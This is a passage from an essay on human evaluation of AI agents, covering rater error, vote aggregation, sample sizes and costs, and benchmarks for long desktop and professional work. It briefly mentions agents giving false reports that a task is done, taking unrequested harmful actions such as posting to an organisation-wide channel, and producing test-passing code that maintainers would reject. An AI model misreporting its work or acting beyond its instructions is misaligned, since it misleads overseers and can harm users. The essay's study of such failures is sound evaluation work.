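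A smaller gap still leaves the agents in the right order, but the order can change when raters make more errors about one agent than another. In an invented example, agent A truly succeeds 55% of the time and agent B 50%, and raters recognise 90% of successes for both. A fails in obvious ways, so raters catch 90% of its failures. B tends to pick up an object that looks almost like the right one, so raters catch only 80%. A then scores 54% and B 55%, which reverses their order. This can happen with any agent whose mistakes are hard to see on a recording. Reference episodes from one old agent would not reveal this problem, so the set should include the kinds of failures that new agents make.

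### What a majority vote can fix

One remedy is to ask several people and take the majority verdict, as SIMA 2's five ratings per video allow. If each of five raters is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$0.9^5+5(0.9^4)(0.1)+10(0.9^3)(0.1^2)\approx 0.991$$

If raters are each right 90% of the time and make errors independently, a majority vote of five is right 99% of the time, and a true gap of 10 points between two agents' success rates appears as 9.8. A majority of three is right 97% of the time. Hu and colleagues had two people judge some episodes and brought in a third only when the two disagreed. This gives the same result as a majority of three if the third person judges independently. It can't correct the result when the first two agree on the wrong answer, and it doesn't apply to the 70% of their agents'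 episodes that only one person judged.

Assuming that raters err independently is optimistic, though. Unlike a momentary lapse, a misleading camera angle or a badly worded instruction affects every rater. Raters who read the agent's reasoning may also all believe the same false report that the task is done.

Suppose each rater is right on 90% of episodes, but all raters misjudge the same 5% and make independent errors on the rest. A majority vote of five is then right on about 95% of episodes, instead of the 99% it would reach if all errors were independent. Adding more raters cannot raise accuracy above 95%, because they would all misjudge the same 5%.

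Shared errors also raise agreement between raters without making them more accurate. Two people with 90% accuracy and independent errors agree on 82% of episodes ($0.9^2+0.1^2$). If both are wrong on the same 5% of episodes and their other errors are independent, they agree on about 91%. Choosing between two equally accurate groups of raters by agreement would therefore favor the group with more shared errors, which a vote cannot correct.

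Agreement between raters is limited evidence of their accuracy, because they can make the same mistakes. If errors were independent and equally common in both directions, the 88.4% agreement in Wang and colleagues' study would imply that each rater was right about 94% of the time. The more misreadings the raters share, the further their accuracy falls below 94%.

### Choosing and checking raters

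Most projects try to screen out unsuitable raters at the start. To judge agents for the second BASALT competition, crowd workers needed at least 10,000 completed jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and an acceptance rate of 99%. Milani and colleagues then gave them a multiple-choice quiz with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player. Workers passed if they got 65% of the checkboxes right, when random ticking would get about half. Those who passed had probably played Minecraft, but the quiz didn't test how they judged agents.

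Jangir and colleagues screened their crowd workers with ten pairs of robot videos with known answers, and workers had to get at least eight right to continue. Someone guessing at random would pass about 5% of the time. A rater who is right on 70% of such pairs would pass 38% of the time, and one who is right on 90% would pass 93% of the time. The quiz is therefore good at removing people who do not pay attention. However, the researchers chose pairs with obvious differences, so passing is weak evidence that someone can tell two similar robots apart.

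Raters can also become careless after they pass. Reference episodes are better for detecting this because they appear at random throughout the work. The Playhouse team used them to check that quality was not declining. They are less useful for assessing individuals quickly. After 20 reference episodes, the standard error for a rater with 90% accuracy is almost 7 percentage points, so a good rater and a mediocre one can easily have the same score. The standard error falls to 3 points after 100 episodes.

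Raters are likely to be more accurate on reference episodes than on the other episodes they judge. Researchers can be sure of the correct verdict only when an episode is fairly clear, and raters do better on clear episodes.

Some researchers ask raters to explain their judgements. Jangir and colleagues report that written reasons made the judgements more accurate, but not by how much, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement was worth the extra time. The reasons are still useful when raters disagree, because a researcher can check whether one of them overlooked something.

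Filtering removes bad work after it has been collected. Milani and colleagues excluded workers who, for example, gave the same answer to every task. This criterion is safe because no honest rater would produce that pattern. Removing people because they often disagree with the majority is riskier. It raises agreement by definition, and a removed rater may have been the only one to notice a detail such as the screenshot coming from a phone.

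Clearer criteria would probably have helped most with the Playhouse's 15 over-strict verdicts. A rule telling raters to ignore unnecessary chat messages would settle one kind of case, and another could say whether a plant on its side counts as part of a row. But each rule also changes what the score measures. If raters must accept the sideways plant, they will agree, but the person who asked for the row may still be unhappy.

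### When both raters are right

Raters can disagree without either being wrong. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of assistants that had both completed a ride booking and asked which had done so more efficiently. Two annotators agreed on all 17 pairs in which one assistant had sent the user more messages than the other. They agreed on 18 of the 23 pairs that differed only in the number of background operations, such as looking up a travel time, with a kappa of 0.66.

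With so few pairs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. But it has a plausible explanation: an extra message takes up the user's time, whereas an extra lookup may be wasted effort or a sensible check that the pickup point suits the user. In an earlier set of votes on pairs of the second kind, people split evenly, 11 to 11, between the assistant with fewer operations and the one with more. Better training could teach annotators to favour one side without making that side correct.

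Attempts in the Playhouse can be ambiguous for at least two reasons. People can disagree about whether an off-white chair is white because colour words have no sharp boundary, and both readings are fair. Raters can also disagree about how many objects are in a room because one is hidden behind a sofa. The recording may not contain enough evidence to settle the count, but a researcher can look it up in the simulator.

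Researchers can often tell noise from a real difference of opinion by showing raters some of the same episodes again weeks later. Raters who were careless the first time will often change their verdict, while those who read the instruction differently will usually repeat theirs. Noise also tends to be spread across many tasks, whereas another reasonable reading of an instruction leads to disagreement each time that instruction is used, whichever agent attempts it. The annotators in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* showed this kind of consistency in what the paper calls their different "dialects". One habitually wrote "clarify" where another wrote "reflect".

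A majority vote handles such cases badly. Suppose 60% of all suitable raters would accept an episode and 40% would reject it, each for a good reason. A panel of five would accept it 68% of the time, so the verdict depends heavily on who is on the panel. That verdict is then counted in the success rate as a 1 or 0, just as a unanimous one would be.

If a test measures whether agents can follow instructions, the simplest way to handle an ambiguous instruction is to rewrite it or accept either reading, as DeepMind's researchers did when an agent lifted the keyboard and not the toy aeroplane. If the test is meant to represent what people really ask for, removing every ambiguous request would make it too easy, because agents also need to work out what people mean. In that case, it is better to keep the request and report how the raters' votes split.

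Measuring how far raters agree requires their individual votes. Wang and colleagues released only the final label for each of their 931 episodes, so other researchers cannot separate the unanimous verdicts from those that needed discussion. Milani and colleagues published every response and an anonymized list of the workers whose answers they had rejected, which lets others apply a different filter and check whether the ranking changes.

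## How many judgements are needed and what they cost

If researchers repeated an evaluation, the success rate would come out slightly different. They might choose other tasks, the agent might act differently on the same task, and raters might give a different verdict on the same recording. With $S$ tasks, $K$ attempts at each task and $R$ ratings of each attempt, the standard error (SE) of the success rate follows from

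$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma_{\text{task}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{attempt}}^2}{SK}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{rating}}^2}{SKR}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance that one source of noise adds to a single verdict. The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. More ratings reduce only the last term, more attempts reduce the last two, and more tasks reduce all three.

### What 1,600 verdicts are worth

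The Standardised Test Suite has 160 scenarios with ten continuations each. At a success rate of 50%, a single verdict has a variance of 0.25. If all 1,600 verdicts were independent, the standard error would be $\sqrt{0.25/1600}$, or 1.25 percentage points.

They are not independent, because an agent finds some scenarios easy and others hard. Suppose that verdicts within a scenario have a correlation of 0.4, so that two continuations of the same scenario get the same verdict 70% of the time instead of 50%. Then

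$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1600}\,(1+9\times 0.4)}\approx 0.027$$

The standard error is now 2.7 points, and the 1,600 verdicts carry about as much information as 350 independent ones. The correlation of 0.4 is only an illustration, because *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* doesn't report one. The paper's error bars are standard errors across all continuations. If the team calculated them as though the continuations were independent, they are too narrow for predicting how an agent would do on other scenarios of the same kind. For someone who cares only about these 160 scenarios, differences in difficulty between them don't add to the error, and the standard error is about 1 point.

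To see what more data would achieve, suppose that each rater is wrong at random on 10% of episodes. These errors contribute $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ to the total variance of 0.25. Differences between scenarios account for another 0.10, which leaves 0.06 for chance in the agent's behaviour.

| Scenarios | Attempts at each | Ratings of each attempt | Total ratings | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
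| 160 | 10 | 1 | 1,600 | 2.68 |
| 160 | 10 | 2 | 3,200 | 2.63 |
| 160 | 20 | 1 | 3,200 | 2.59 |
| 320 | 5 | 1 | 1,600 | 2.02 |
| 320 | 10 | 1 | 3,200 | 1.90 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1 | 1,600 | 1.25 |

Doubling the ratings or the attempts barely helps here. Spreading the original 1,600 ratings over twice as many scenarios helps much more and takes no extra rating time.

But new scenarios take time to write. If writing one takes as long as giving $m$ verdicts, the best number of attempts per scenario for a fixed budget is $\sqrt{m \times 0.15/0.10}$, where 0.15 is the variance from attempts and ratings together. For $m=20$ this gives five or six attempts. The preparation time is shared among all the agents tested on a suite, though, and the Playhouse team tested more than 500 on the same one. With that many agents, even a scenario that took as long to prepare as 500 verdicts would add only one verdict's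 worth of work per agent, and the best number of attempts would be one or two. A team that expects to test many agents should probably put more effort into scenarios, unless it also wants to measure how consistently an agent succeeds at each one.

Extra ratings make more sense when attempts take more work. With a real robot, someone has to put the objects back after every attempt, while another rater can judge the video in a minute or two. A majority vote also reduces the bias from rating errors, which this calculation leaves out.

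### The same tasks for every agent

Giving two agents the same tasks makes the comparison between them more precise, because neither can score higher just by drawing easier ones.

In the example above, two agents tested on separate sets of 160 scenarios would have a standard error of 3.8 points on the difference between their scores. If they were tested on the same 160 scenarios, and the scenarios' difficulty for one agent had a correlation of 0.8 with their difficulty for the other, the standard error would fall to 2.1 points. A five-point lead, unconvincing at 1.3 standard errors, would become fairly convincing at 2.4. To get the same standard error with separate sets, the researchers would need more than three times as many scenarios in each.

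The benefit is smaller when agents have different strengths. The three best entries in the first BASALT competition each did well on a different task, so a task that was easy for one was not necessarily easy for the others.

### Hours of human work

The Playhouse team's live evaluation used about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or about 183 hours of one person's time in the environment. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that the Standardised Test Suite needed less than a sixth of the human hours, which implies at most 31 hours per agent. For the second BASALT competition, Milani and colleagues counted 273 hours for 3,049 comparisons, which works out to 5.4 minutes each, though they report an average of 5.12 minutes.

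| Evaluation | Human time | Judgements | Time per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live sessions, one Playhouse agent | 183 hours | about 7,700 instructions | 1.4 minutes |
| Standardised Test Suite, one agent | at most 31 hours | 1,600 continuations | at most 1.2 minutes |
| BASALT 2022, 17 players on four tasks | 273 hours | 3,049 comparisons | 5.4 minutes |

The table suggests that most of the Playhouse team's saving came from collecting fewer verdicts, although the team attributes it to the speed of judging a recording. Live judgement took only slightly longer per instruction than the upper limit for the suite. The team could use fewer verdicts partly because every agent faced the same scenarios.

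The team also reports evaluating 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer annotators. If each annotator worked the same hours as before, annotator time per agent fell by a factor of about 7.3, which is consistent with "over 6x". Live sessions for 500 agents would have taken roughly 92,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person. The suite would have taken about 15,000 hours, plus the one-time work of finding the scenarios and building the software to restore them.

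BASALT's 273 hours come to about 16 hours per player, less than either Playhouse method. Those hours gave each player a position in a ranking on four tasks, but no success rate. They also covered an average of nine separate answers and a written reason per comparison.

Some tasks took more work per decisive answer than others because more of their comparisons ended in draws. The 2022 retrospective by Milani and colleagues reports 201 draws in 722 comparisons for finding a cave, but 320 in 731 for building a house. Dividing the hours of work by the number of comparisons that weren't draws gives about 7 minutes per decisive answer for the cave and 11 for the house. The organisers collected extra comparisons for the animal pen, and say they did so for the house too, because the agents were harder to tell apart on these tasks.

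### What the raters were paid

Milani and colleagues also published their budget. They expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it, intending a wage of $15 an hour. Workers finished in about a third of that time, so they earned about $43.95 an hour. The whole evaluation cost $14,849.16, or $4.87 per comparison in the final dataset and about $870 per player.

At $3.75 each, the 3,049 comparisons account for $11,434 of this. The rest includes bonuses for workers who helped find problems with the form, and probably platform fees and payments for some of the 417 discarded answers. Judging the agents cost more than the $10,000 the team had set aside to pay contractors for demonstrations that entrants could use for training.

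A short pilot could have given a better estimate of the time, though lower pay might have attracted less careful workers. At $15 an hour, the labour to evaluate one agent would cost about $2,750 live in the Playhouse and at most $460 with the suite. DeepMind's real costs may have been quite different.

### How small a gap can be detected

The number of trials depends mainly on how close the two agents are. If their true success rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$, a standard approximation for the trials needed per agent is

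$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\bigl[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\bigr]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

For success rates near 50%, detecting a 20-point gap between two agents takes about 100 trials per agent, a 10-point gap about 400 and a 5-point gap about 1,600. Halving the gap requires about four times as many trials. These counts give an 80% chance of detecting the gap, with a 5% risk of reporting one that does not exist.

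Robotics researchers often run only 10 to 60 trials, according to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* Their sequential test, STEP, lets an evaluator check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, stopping at the first significant result would raise the risk of a false alarm far above 5%, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck.

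Before starting, the evaluator chooses the maximum number of trials and the total risk they will accept. STEP spreads that risk evenly over the possible stopping points. For each point, it calculates which combinations of successes would justify a decision without exceeding the risk allowed up to that point. The evaluator then only has to look up the current totals. If the trials run out before a decision is reached, the result is inconclusive.

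Snyder and colleagues applied it to real robots:

| Comparison | Success rates | Formula's estimate per side | Result with STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | about 20 | Decided after 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | about 10 | Decided after 8 to 13 |
| Carrot on a plate, more and less clutter | 59% and 68% | about 450 | Undecided after 100 |
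| Carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | about 490 | Undecided after 100 |

The last column gives ranges because the limit was set at 50, 200 or 500 trials. A higher limit delayed an easy decision by only a few trials, so evaluators lose little by setting it high enough for a difficult one. The researchers estimate that the two carrot comparisons would have needed a limit of about 500.

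STEP assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions of interest. The towel test used five starting arrangements, each repeated ten times. Its conclusion is sound for those five but is weaker evidence about other arrangements. With the same correlation of 0.4 as before, 50 such trials would give only about as much information as 11 independent ones. Evaluators can use sequential testing to decide when they have enough trials, but it can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks.

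### Partial credit needs fewer trials

A score for partial progress can separate two agents sooner than success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced a sequential test for such scores, called N-SCORE. It resembles a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the new policy will do better. After each pair of trials, the stake changes to

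$$X_{n+1}=\bigl(1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\bigr)X_n$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the progress scores of the new and old policies, from 0 to 1, and $\xi$ is the size of the bet, set before the pair is scored. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop at 20 and declare the new policy better. With $\xi=0.5$, if the new policy scores 0.4 higher on every pair, the stake grows by 20% with each pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs. If it scores only 0.1 higher on every pair, this takes 62 pairs.

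On five household tasks with real robots, tests of progress needed 286 trials in total, compared with 376 for STEP using success or failure and 500 for a fixed test. On five other tasks in simulation, they needed 598, 1,280 and 2,000 trials respectively. On an apple-cutting task, progress scores separated the policies after 29 trials each, but success rates still had not separated them after 50.

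But the two kinds of test measure different things. A policy that gets further before failing has made progress, but it may not finish the task more often. For someone who wants a cut apple, the lack of a clear difference in success over 50 trials may be the more relevant result.

### A hundred comparisons or 1,400 trials

Atreya and colleagues tested how many comparisons RoboArena needed by ranking its seven policies from random subsets of the data. About 100 comparisons were enough for a ranking that correlated well with the reference, and more comparisons improved it. This is encouraging for small laboratories, because 100 comparisons require only 200 robot attempts.

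Snyder and colleagues needed far more data from the same benchmark to show that four policies all differed from one another. N-SCORE took 1,419 trials, while an older method used 1,881 and still failed to separate two of the four policies.

These findings are compatible, because a ranking can be nearly right without giving good evidence for each place in it. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so 100 random comparisons include about five of each pair. If one policy would beat another 60% of the time, it would still lose at least three of five comparisons about 32% of the time. Results against the other policies help to place both, and large gaps are easy to see, so the overall order can be good while the order of policies of similar quality is still uncertain. A hundred comparisons may therefore be enough to decide which policies deserve further work, but not to show that a new policy is slightly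 better than the previous best.

### Choosing the next comparison

Adaptive sampling uses the results so far to choose the next comparison. BASALT's system in 2022 picked the pair whose result would reduce TrueSkill's uncertainty the most. Suppose agents A and B have means of 30 and 29, with a standard deviation of 1 each after many comparisons. C is new, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. Another comparison between A and B would reduce their standard deviations only to about 0.99. A comparison between A and C would reduce C's to about 6.5 on average, so the system should compare A and C next.

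Comparisons are also more informative when the agents are closely matched. If C faced an agent with a mean of 45, it would almost certainly lose, and the result would reduce the variance of C's score by less than a quarter as much as a match against an equal would. After a few comparisons, the system can roughly estimate C's score and pair C with similar agents.

This works less well when raters cannot tell similar agents apart, because the pairs with the least predictable winner may also produce the most draws. Reducing total uncertainty is also a different goal from finding the winner. A competition that pays only the top three should spend more of its budget comparing the agents near third place than ordering the bottom five.

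RoboArena chose its pairs at random, so adaptive sampling might reduce its 100 comparisons further. With robots, the work each trial takes also matters, because changing the task can mean rearranging the objects or even using another robot. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) describes a method that weighs the information expected from a trial against that work. The method predicts which tasks are similar from their wording, so a result on one task is also used to estimate results on similar ones.

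*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) applies the idea to a single policy. After some initial trials, a statistical model predicts how the policy would perform in untested conditions. One selection rule chooses the trial that would reveal the most about the model's parameters, and another chooses the one that would most improve its predictions. The second seems closer to what an evaluator wants, but both depend on a model fitted to only a few real trials. Snyder and colleagues object that active selection does not by itself limit the risk of declaring the wrong winner, so researchers still need a suitable test for the final claim.

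### Sharing the work between laboratories

RoboArena also divides the work among evaluators through a credit system. Evaluators earn one credit for each comparison they run, and can use each credit to have one of their own policies compared with another from the pool. A laboratory that wants 100 comparisons of its policy therefore has to run 100 for others. This takes about as much effort as testing the policy in its own laboratory, but covers many more rooms, objects and instructions. Several institutions have agreed to sponsor a basic budget for researchers who have no robot.

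The credit exchange doesn't cover everything that evaluation requires. The owners of a policy have to host it on their own server, and a specially trained evaluator first supervises each new policy on a few tasks, ready to intervene if it might damage the robot. The credits also reward the number of comparisons regardless of quality, so an evaluator who sets trivial tasks or votes carelessly earns as much as a careful one. Making credits depend partly on agreement with known results could discourage this, but somebody would have to produce those results.

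### Waiting for the results

Slow evaluation can be as harmful as expensive evaluation. Shah and colleagues finished judging the first BASALT competition only about a week before the workshop for presenting the results, even though they had received fewer entries than expected. They advise future organisers to allow at least three months. Judging the second competition took 273 hours of work, spread between November 2022 and January 2023. Organisers also need time to recruit raters, fix problems with the form and check the written reasons for signs of carelessness.

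In 2021, the public leaderboard had too few ratings to rank agents reliably, so entrants could not tell whether a change had improved their agent. The organisers held a prize draw to encourage people to contribute ratings. Judging all 271 of that year's submissions at the 2022 evaluation's rate of 16 hours per player would have taken more than 4,300 hours. Shah and colleagues recommend that organisers either make such a leaderboard accurate or remove it, since an entrant who trusts a random ordering may abandon a good idea.

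## Judging long and expert work

A rater watching a robot lift a cup can usually see the whole task at once. An agent working on a desktop computer may take hundreds of steps across several programs, and its success can depend on a single screen. When the agent produces work such as a floor plan or a legal memo, the rater may also need professional knowledge to spot its flaws.

### A pentagon in place of a triangle

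*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of long desktop recordings with known verdicts. Half of them have at least 121 steps, and the longest has 358. Human annotators, not agents, carried out the tasks. They wrote pairs of instructions that differed in only one requirement, then followed both and recorded the screen. Each recording should be a success when paired with its own instruction. The researchers created failures by swapping the two recordings in a pair, so each failure still shows a competent person finishing a sensible task.

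One instruction asks for a logo with a triangular accent, made in the graphics programs Inkscape and GIMP. In the swapped 115-step recording, someone draws a pentagon instead. The later steps recolour and export the logo as requested, so a rater who only checks that a finished logo exists would accept the recording.

The last screen often contains little evidence of whether the agent followed the instruction. A model given the instruction and only the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%, no better than guessing. A model that saw the whole recording but not the instruction accepted about 99% of recordings, whether swapped or not. These tests used models, but a person given the same material would also lack the evidence to judge.

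### Why successes were harder to confirm

Reviewers spent 212.5 hours on the 850 swapped recordings, an average of 15 minutes each, and confirmed all of them as failures. The recordings themselves average about 12 minutes, so reviewing them took only slightly longer than their running time. The work probably went quickly because one clear violation is enough to reject an episode, and reviewers could tell from the pair of instructions where a violation was likely.

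This was a small part of the total. The company that supplied the annotators reported 6,077.5 hours, or 7.15 per recording, with four hours spent creating it and 3.15 reviewing it in several rounds. Reviewing took about 16 times as long as playing the recordings through. The company had originally estimated 1,960 hours, but aligning the annotators' standards required extra rounds of review.

The recordings that were supposed to be correct caused more trouble. Of the 850, reviewers accepted 388 without arbitration and another 135 after it. They dropped the remaining 327 (38%) because they could not settle their doubts. The people who made these recordings had been trying to follow the instruction, and some of their attempts may have been good, since an unclear instruction or missing evidence can also leave a doubt.

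An episode succeeds only if it meets every requirement, so a careful rater is more likely to fail correct work by mistake when the task is long. Suppose a rater wrongly marks each requirement as unmet 3% of the time, independently. A faultless episode would then pass 74% of the time with ten requirements ($0.97^{10}$), but only 40% of the time with 30. A rater who skims would raise fewer false doubts but could miss real errors.

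Lù and colleagues then tested eleven models as judges. On the hard part of the collection, 528 items that three other models often got wrong, the best judge reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9%. It rejected 90.0% of the failures but accepted only 71.8% of the successes. The researchers did not collect independent verdicts from several people, so there is no human figure for comparison.

The result may not carry over to agents' own episodes. In the swapped recordings, people worked competently towards a slightly different goal, whereas agents also crash, stall and repeat themselves, which can be much easier to spot. Dropping the disputed recordings also probably left clearer successes than a rater would see in ordinary work.

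### Finished tasks with harmful side effects

The annotators sorted the swapped recordings into three kinds of failure, except for six that have no label:

| Failure | Meaning | Recordings | Named correctly by the best overall judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mistake | The main goal is not achieved | 273 | 77.7% |
| Misunderstanding | A coherent attempt misreads a detail, without outside harm | 339 | 72.9% |
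| Bad side effect | The goal is achieved, but an unrequested action causes harm, risk or extra work | 232 | 24.1% |

One side effect occurs in a recording of a person using Trello, a planning tool, and Slack, a messaging service. The person completes the project work but posts the update to a channel that everyone in the organisation reads, which the instruction did not ask for. One strong model accepted this recording and another rejected it.

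The last column counts a harmful recording only if the judge rejected it and named the right kind of failure. The best judge may therefore have rejected many more harmful recordings than the 24.1% counted, but for other reasons. Even so, every judge named side effects less often than any other kind of failure.

Human raters are likely to find unwanted side effects difficult to judge. They can check an agent's work against each requirement in the instruction, but no instruction lists everything the agent should leave alone. To notice that a message went to the wrong audience, a rater has to watch the whole episode and know enough about the setting. A success rate also hides how serious a failure was, because it counts a badly drawn pentagon, which a designer can redraw in a minute, the same as a message wrongly sent to a whole company, which can't be undone.

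Raters also have to decide which departures from the instruction matter. Reviewers marked one recording as a success, but a model rejected it on the grounds that a code project had been copied to the program's default folder instead of the folder named in the instruction. If the model was right about the folder, a stricter reviewer could justify rejecting the recording too.

### Labelling every step

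*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single verdict on a long episode with many small ones. A language model divided each of 305 desktop tasks into subgoals that the agent must complete in order, and people corrected the lists. Tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average. For example, a request to add a closing slide to a presentation has four: open the file, create a slide at the end, change its title and save the file under a new name.

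Annotators then went through an agent's episode and answered four questions about every step. A reviewer labelled the same episode without seeing their answers, which gives an estimate of how far two people agree:

| Question about the step | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working towards? | 0.987 |
| Is that subgoal possible in this environment? | 0.847 |
| Did the step bring it closer? | 0.869 |
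| Did the step complete it? | 0.940 |

These values are high, partly because the rules leave little room for disagreement. Annotators could choose only the subgoal of the previous step or the next one in order, and if they marked a subgoal as impossible, they had to answer "no" to the last two questions. The values are lower for questions that need more judgement. For example, a menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu, and annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a step that adds both a feature and a bug to a program counts as progress.

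In the team's first plan, reviewers only commented on the annotators' work. The reviewers were good at pointing out particular mistakes but struggled to cover a whole episode, so the team had them label the episode themselves first. If a reviewer disagreed with the annotator on more than 5% of the steps, the annotator had to revise the work.

The 67,264 labels took more than 5,000 hours of human work, or about 18 minutes per step. Labelling each episode took about 16 hours, roughly five times the review time per recording in *AgentHorizon*, although the episodes were shorter.

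### Process and outcome

If scoring covers only the final outcome, an agent that fails at the first subgoal gets the same zero as one that fails at the ninth. Labelling each subgoal separates the two and can change which agent looks better. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 completed all the feasible subgoals in 77.7% of *OSWorld-Pro* tasks, compared with 74.4% for GPT-5.6-Luna. But Luna completed 93.2% of all feasible subgoals, compared with 86.7% for Opus. When Luna failed a task, it presumably tended to miss only a small part of it.

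With 305 tasks, Opus's 3.3-point lead on whole tasks could easily be due to chance. A model judged these episodes, because people had labelled only the episodes used to check the model. It agreed with the human labels about whether a subgoal was completed 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a second person.

Step labels also show wasted effort. In one episode, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. This would matter to a user who waits for the agent or pays for each step, but judging only the finished file would not reveal it.

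However, judging the process can miss problems that inspecting the result would catch. A subgoal counts as completed if any step completed it, so an agent may keep credit for a slide it later damages by accident. The labels also have no category for harm. If an agent sent an unwanted message while editing the presentation, annotators would mark the step as unrelated to any subgoal, just as they would a harmless detour.

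A person who wants the presentation cares most about the outcome, as long as the agent did nothing harmful along the way. Developers get more from the process labels, because they can see whether an agent needs to click more accurately or give up sooner on something impossible. For long tasks, evaluators probably need to judge the outcome and check separately for harmful actions, but label individual steps in only a sample of episodes.

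### Comparing agents' work with a professional's

Two benchmarks from October 2025 use human raters to judge finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, including animations, product designs and architectural plans. Each project comes with the original brief and the work a person delivered, which took a median of 11.5 hours. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), created for OpenAI, contains tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, and experts compared the results on 220 of them.

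| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Trained evaluators and subject experts | Professionals in the same occupation |
| Compared with | A freelancer's work, labelled as the reference | A professional's work, unlabelled |
| Question | Would a reasonable client accept this as at least as good? | Which is better, or are they equal? |
| Average time | 11.4 minutes | 109 minutes |
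| Agreement | 94.4% | 71%, with half credit if only one rater declares a tie |

The first agreement figure is less impressive than it looks. The best agent in the original test succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and two raters who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree 94% of the time. On GDPval's measure, raters who chose at random between "better", "worse" and "equal" would score 56%. Its experts scored higher, but they often disagreed.

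GDPval's graders had a harder job than the Remote Labor Index's evaluators. The best model in GDPval at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons, so the two pieces of work were often close in quality. In the Remote Labor Index, agents made mistakes such as delivering an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, so they could judge days of work in a few minutes.

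Mazeika and colleagues checked every success verdict themselves, which protected the score against generous raters. They also re-examined 50 random cases and found no good work that the raters had rejected. But with only 50 cases, as many as 5.8% of rejections could still have been wrong, which is more than twice the best agent's score at the time.

Scores have since risen. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, partly because of better software around the model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. At that rate, checking every success means reviewing about 100 projects for a single agent, instead of six.

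Mazeika and colleagues predicted that agreement would fall as the work improved, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and allowing more time. A new measurement of agreement would also be more informative, because chance agreement is only 52% at an acceptance rate of 41%. Agreement of 94% would therefore be strong evidence of consistent judgement.

A win rate does not measure how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the professional's. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning that the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's. The team did not review the deliverables that had won, so these figures exclude any dangerous errors that the first experts overlooked in them.

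Even a reliable verdict on a deliverable does not show that an agent can do the whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, and none met its standard for employees.

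### What tests miss in code

Human judgement can be useful even in software, where programmers already write tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source projects, and an agent succeeds if its code change passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares those results with the judgement of four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 changes by AI agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

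The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after the results were adjusted for their strictness. On average, agents' success rates were 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests. Some changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to people who must maintain the code for years.

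For the adjustment, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. This is the earlier correction for rating errors, with sensitivity set to 68% and specificity to 100%. It assumes that every merged change deserved to be accepted and that maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, the same 34% would mean a true rate of 41%.

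The baseline is also uncertain, because with 47 changes, the maintainers' true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Some of their strictness may come from reviewing old issues without their usual automated checks. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge, so many of the changes they rejected were close to ready.

The agents in this study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may write cleaner code. They had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the change after a maintainer's comments. The results are good evidence that passing the tests and being acceptable to a maintainer are different standards, but weaker evidence about how useful an agent is to someone who can ask it for corrections.

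### When the rater could not have done the task

The maintainers could have written the changes they reviewed, and GDPval's experts are professionals in the kind of work they judge. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 categories of work, and an evaluator may judge a jewellery design without being able to produce one.

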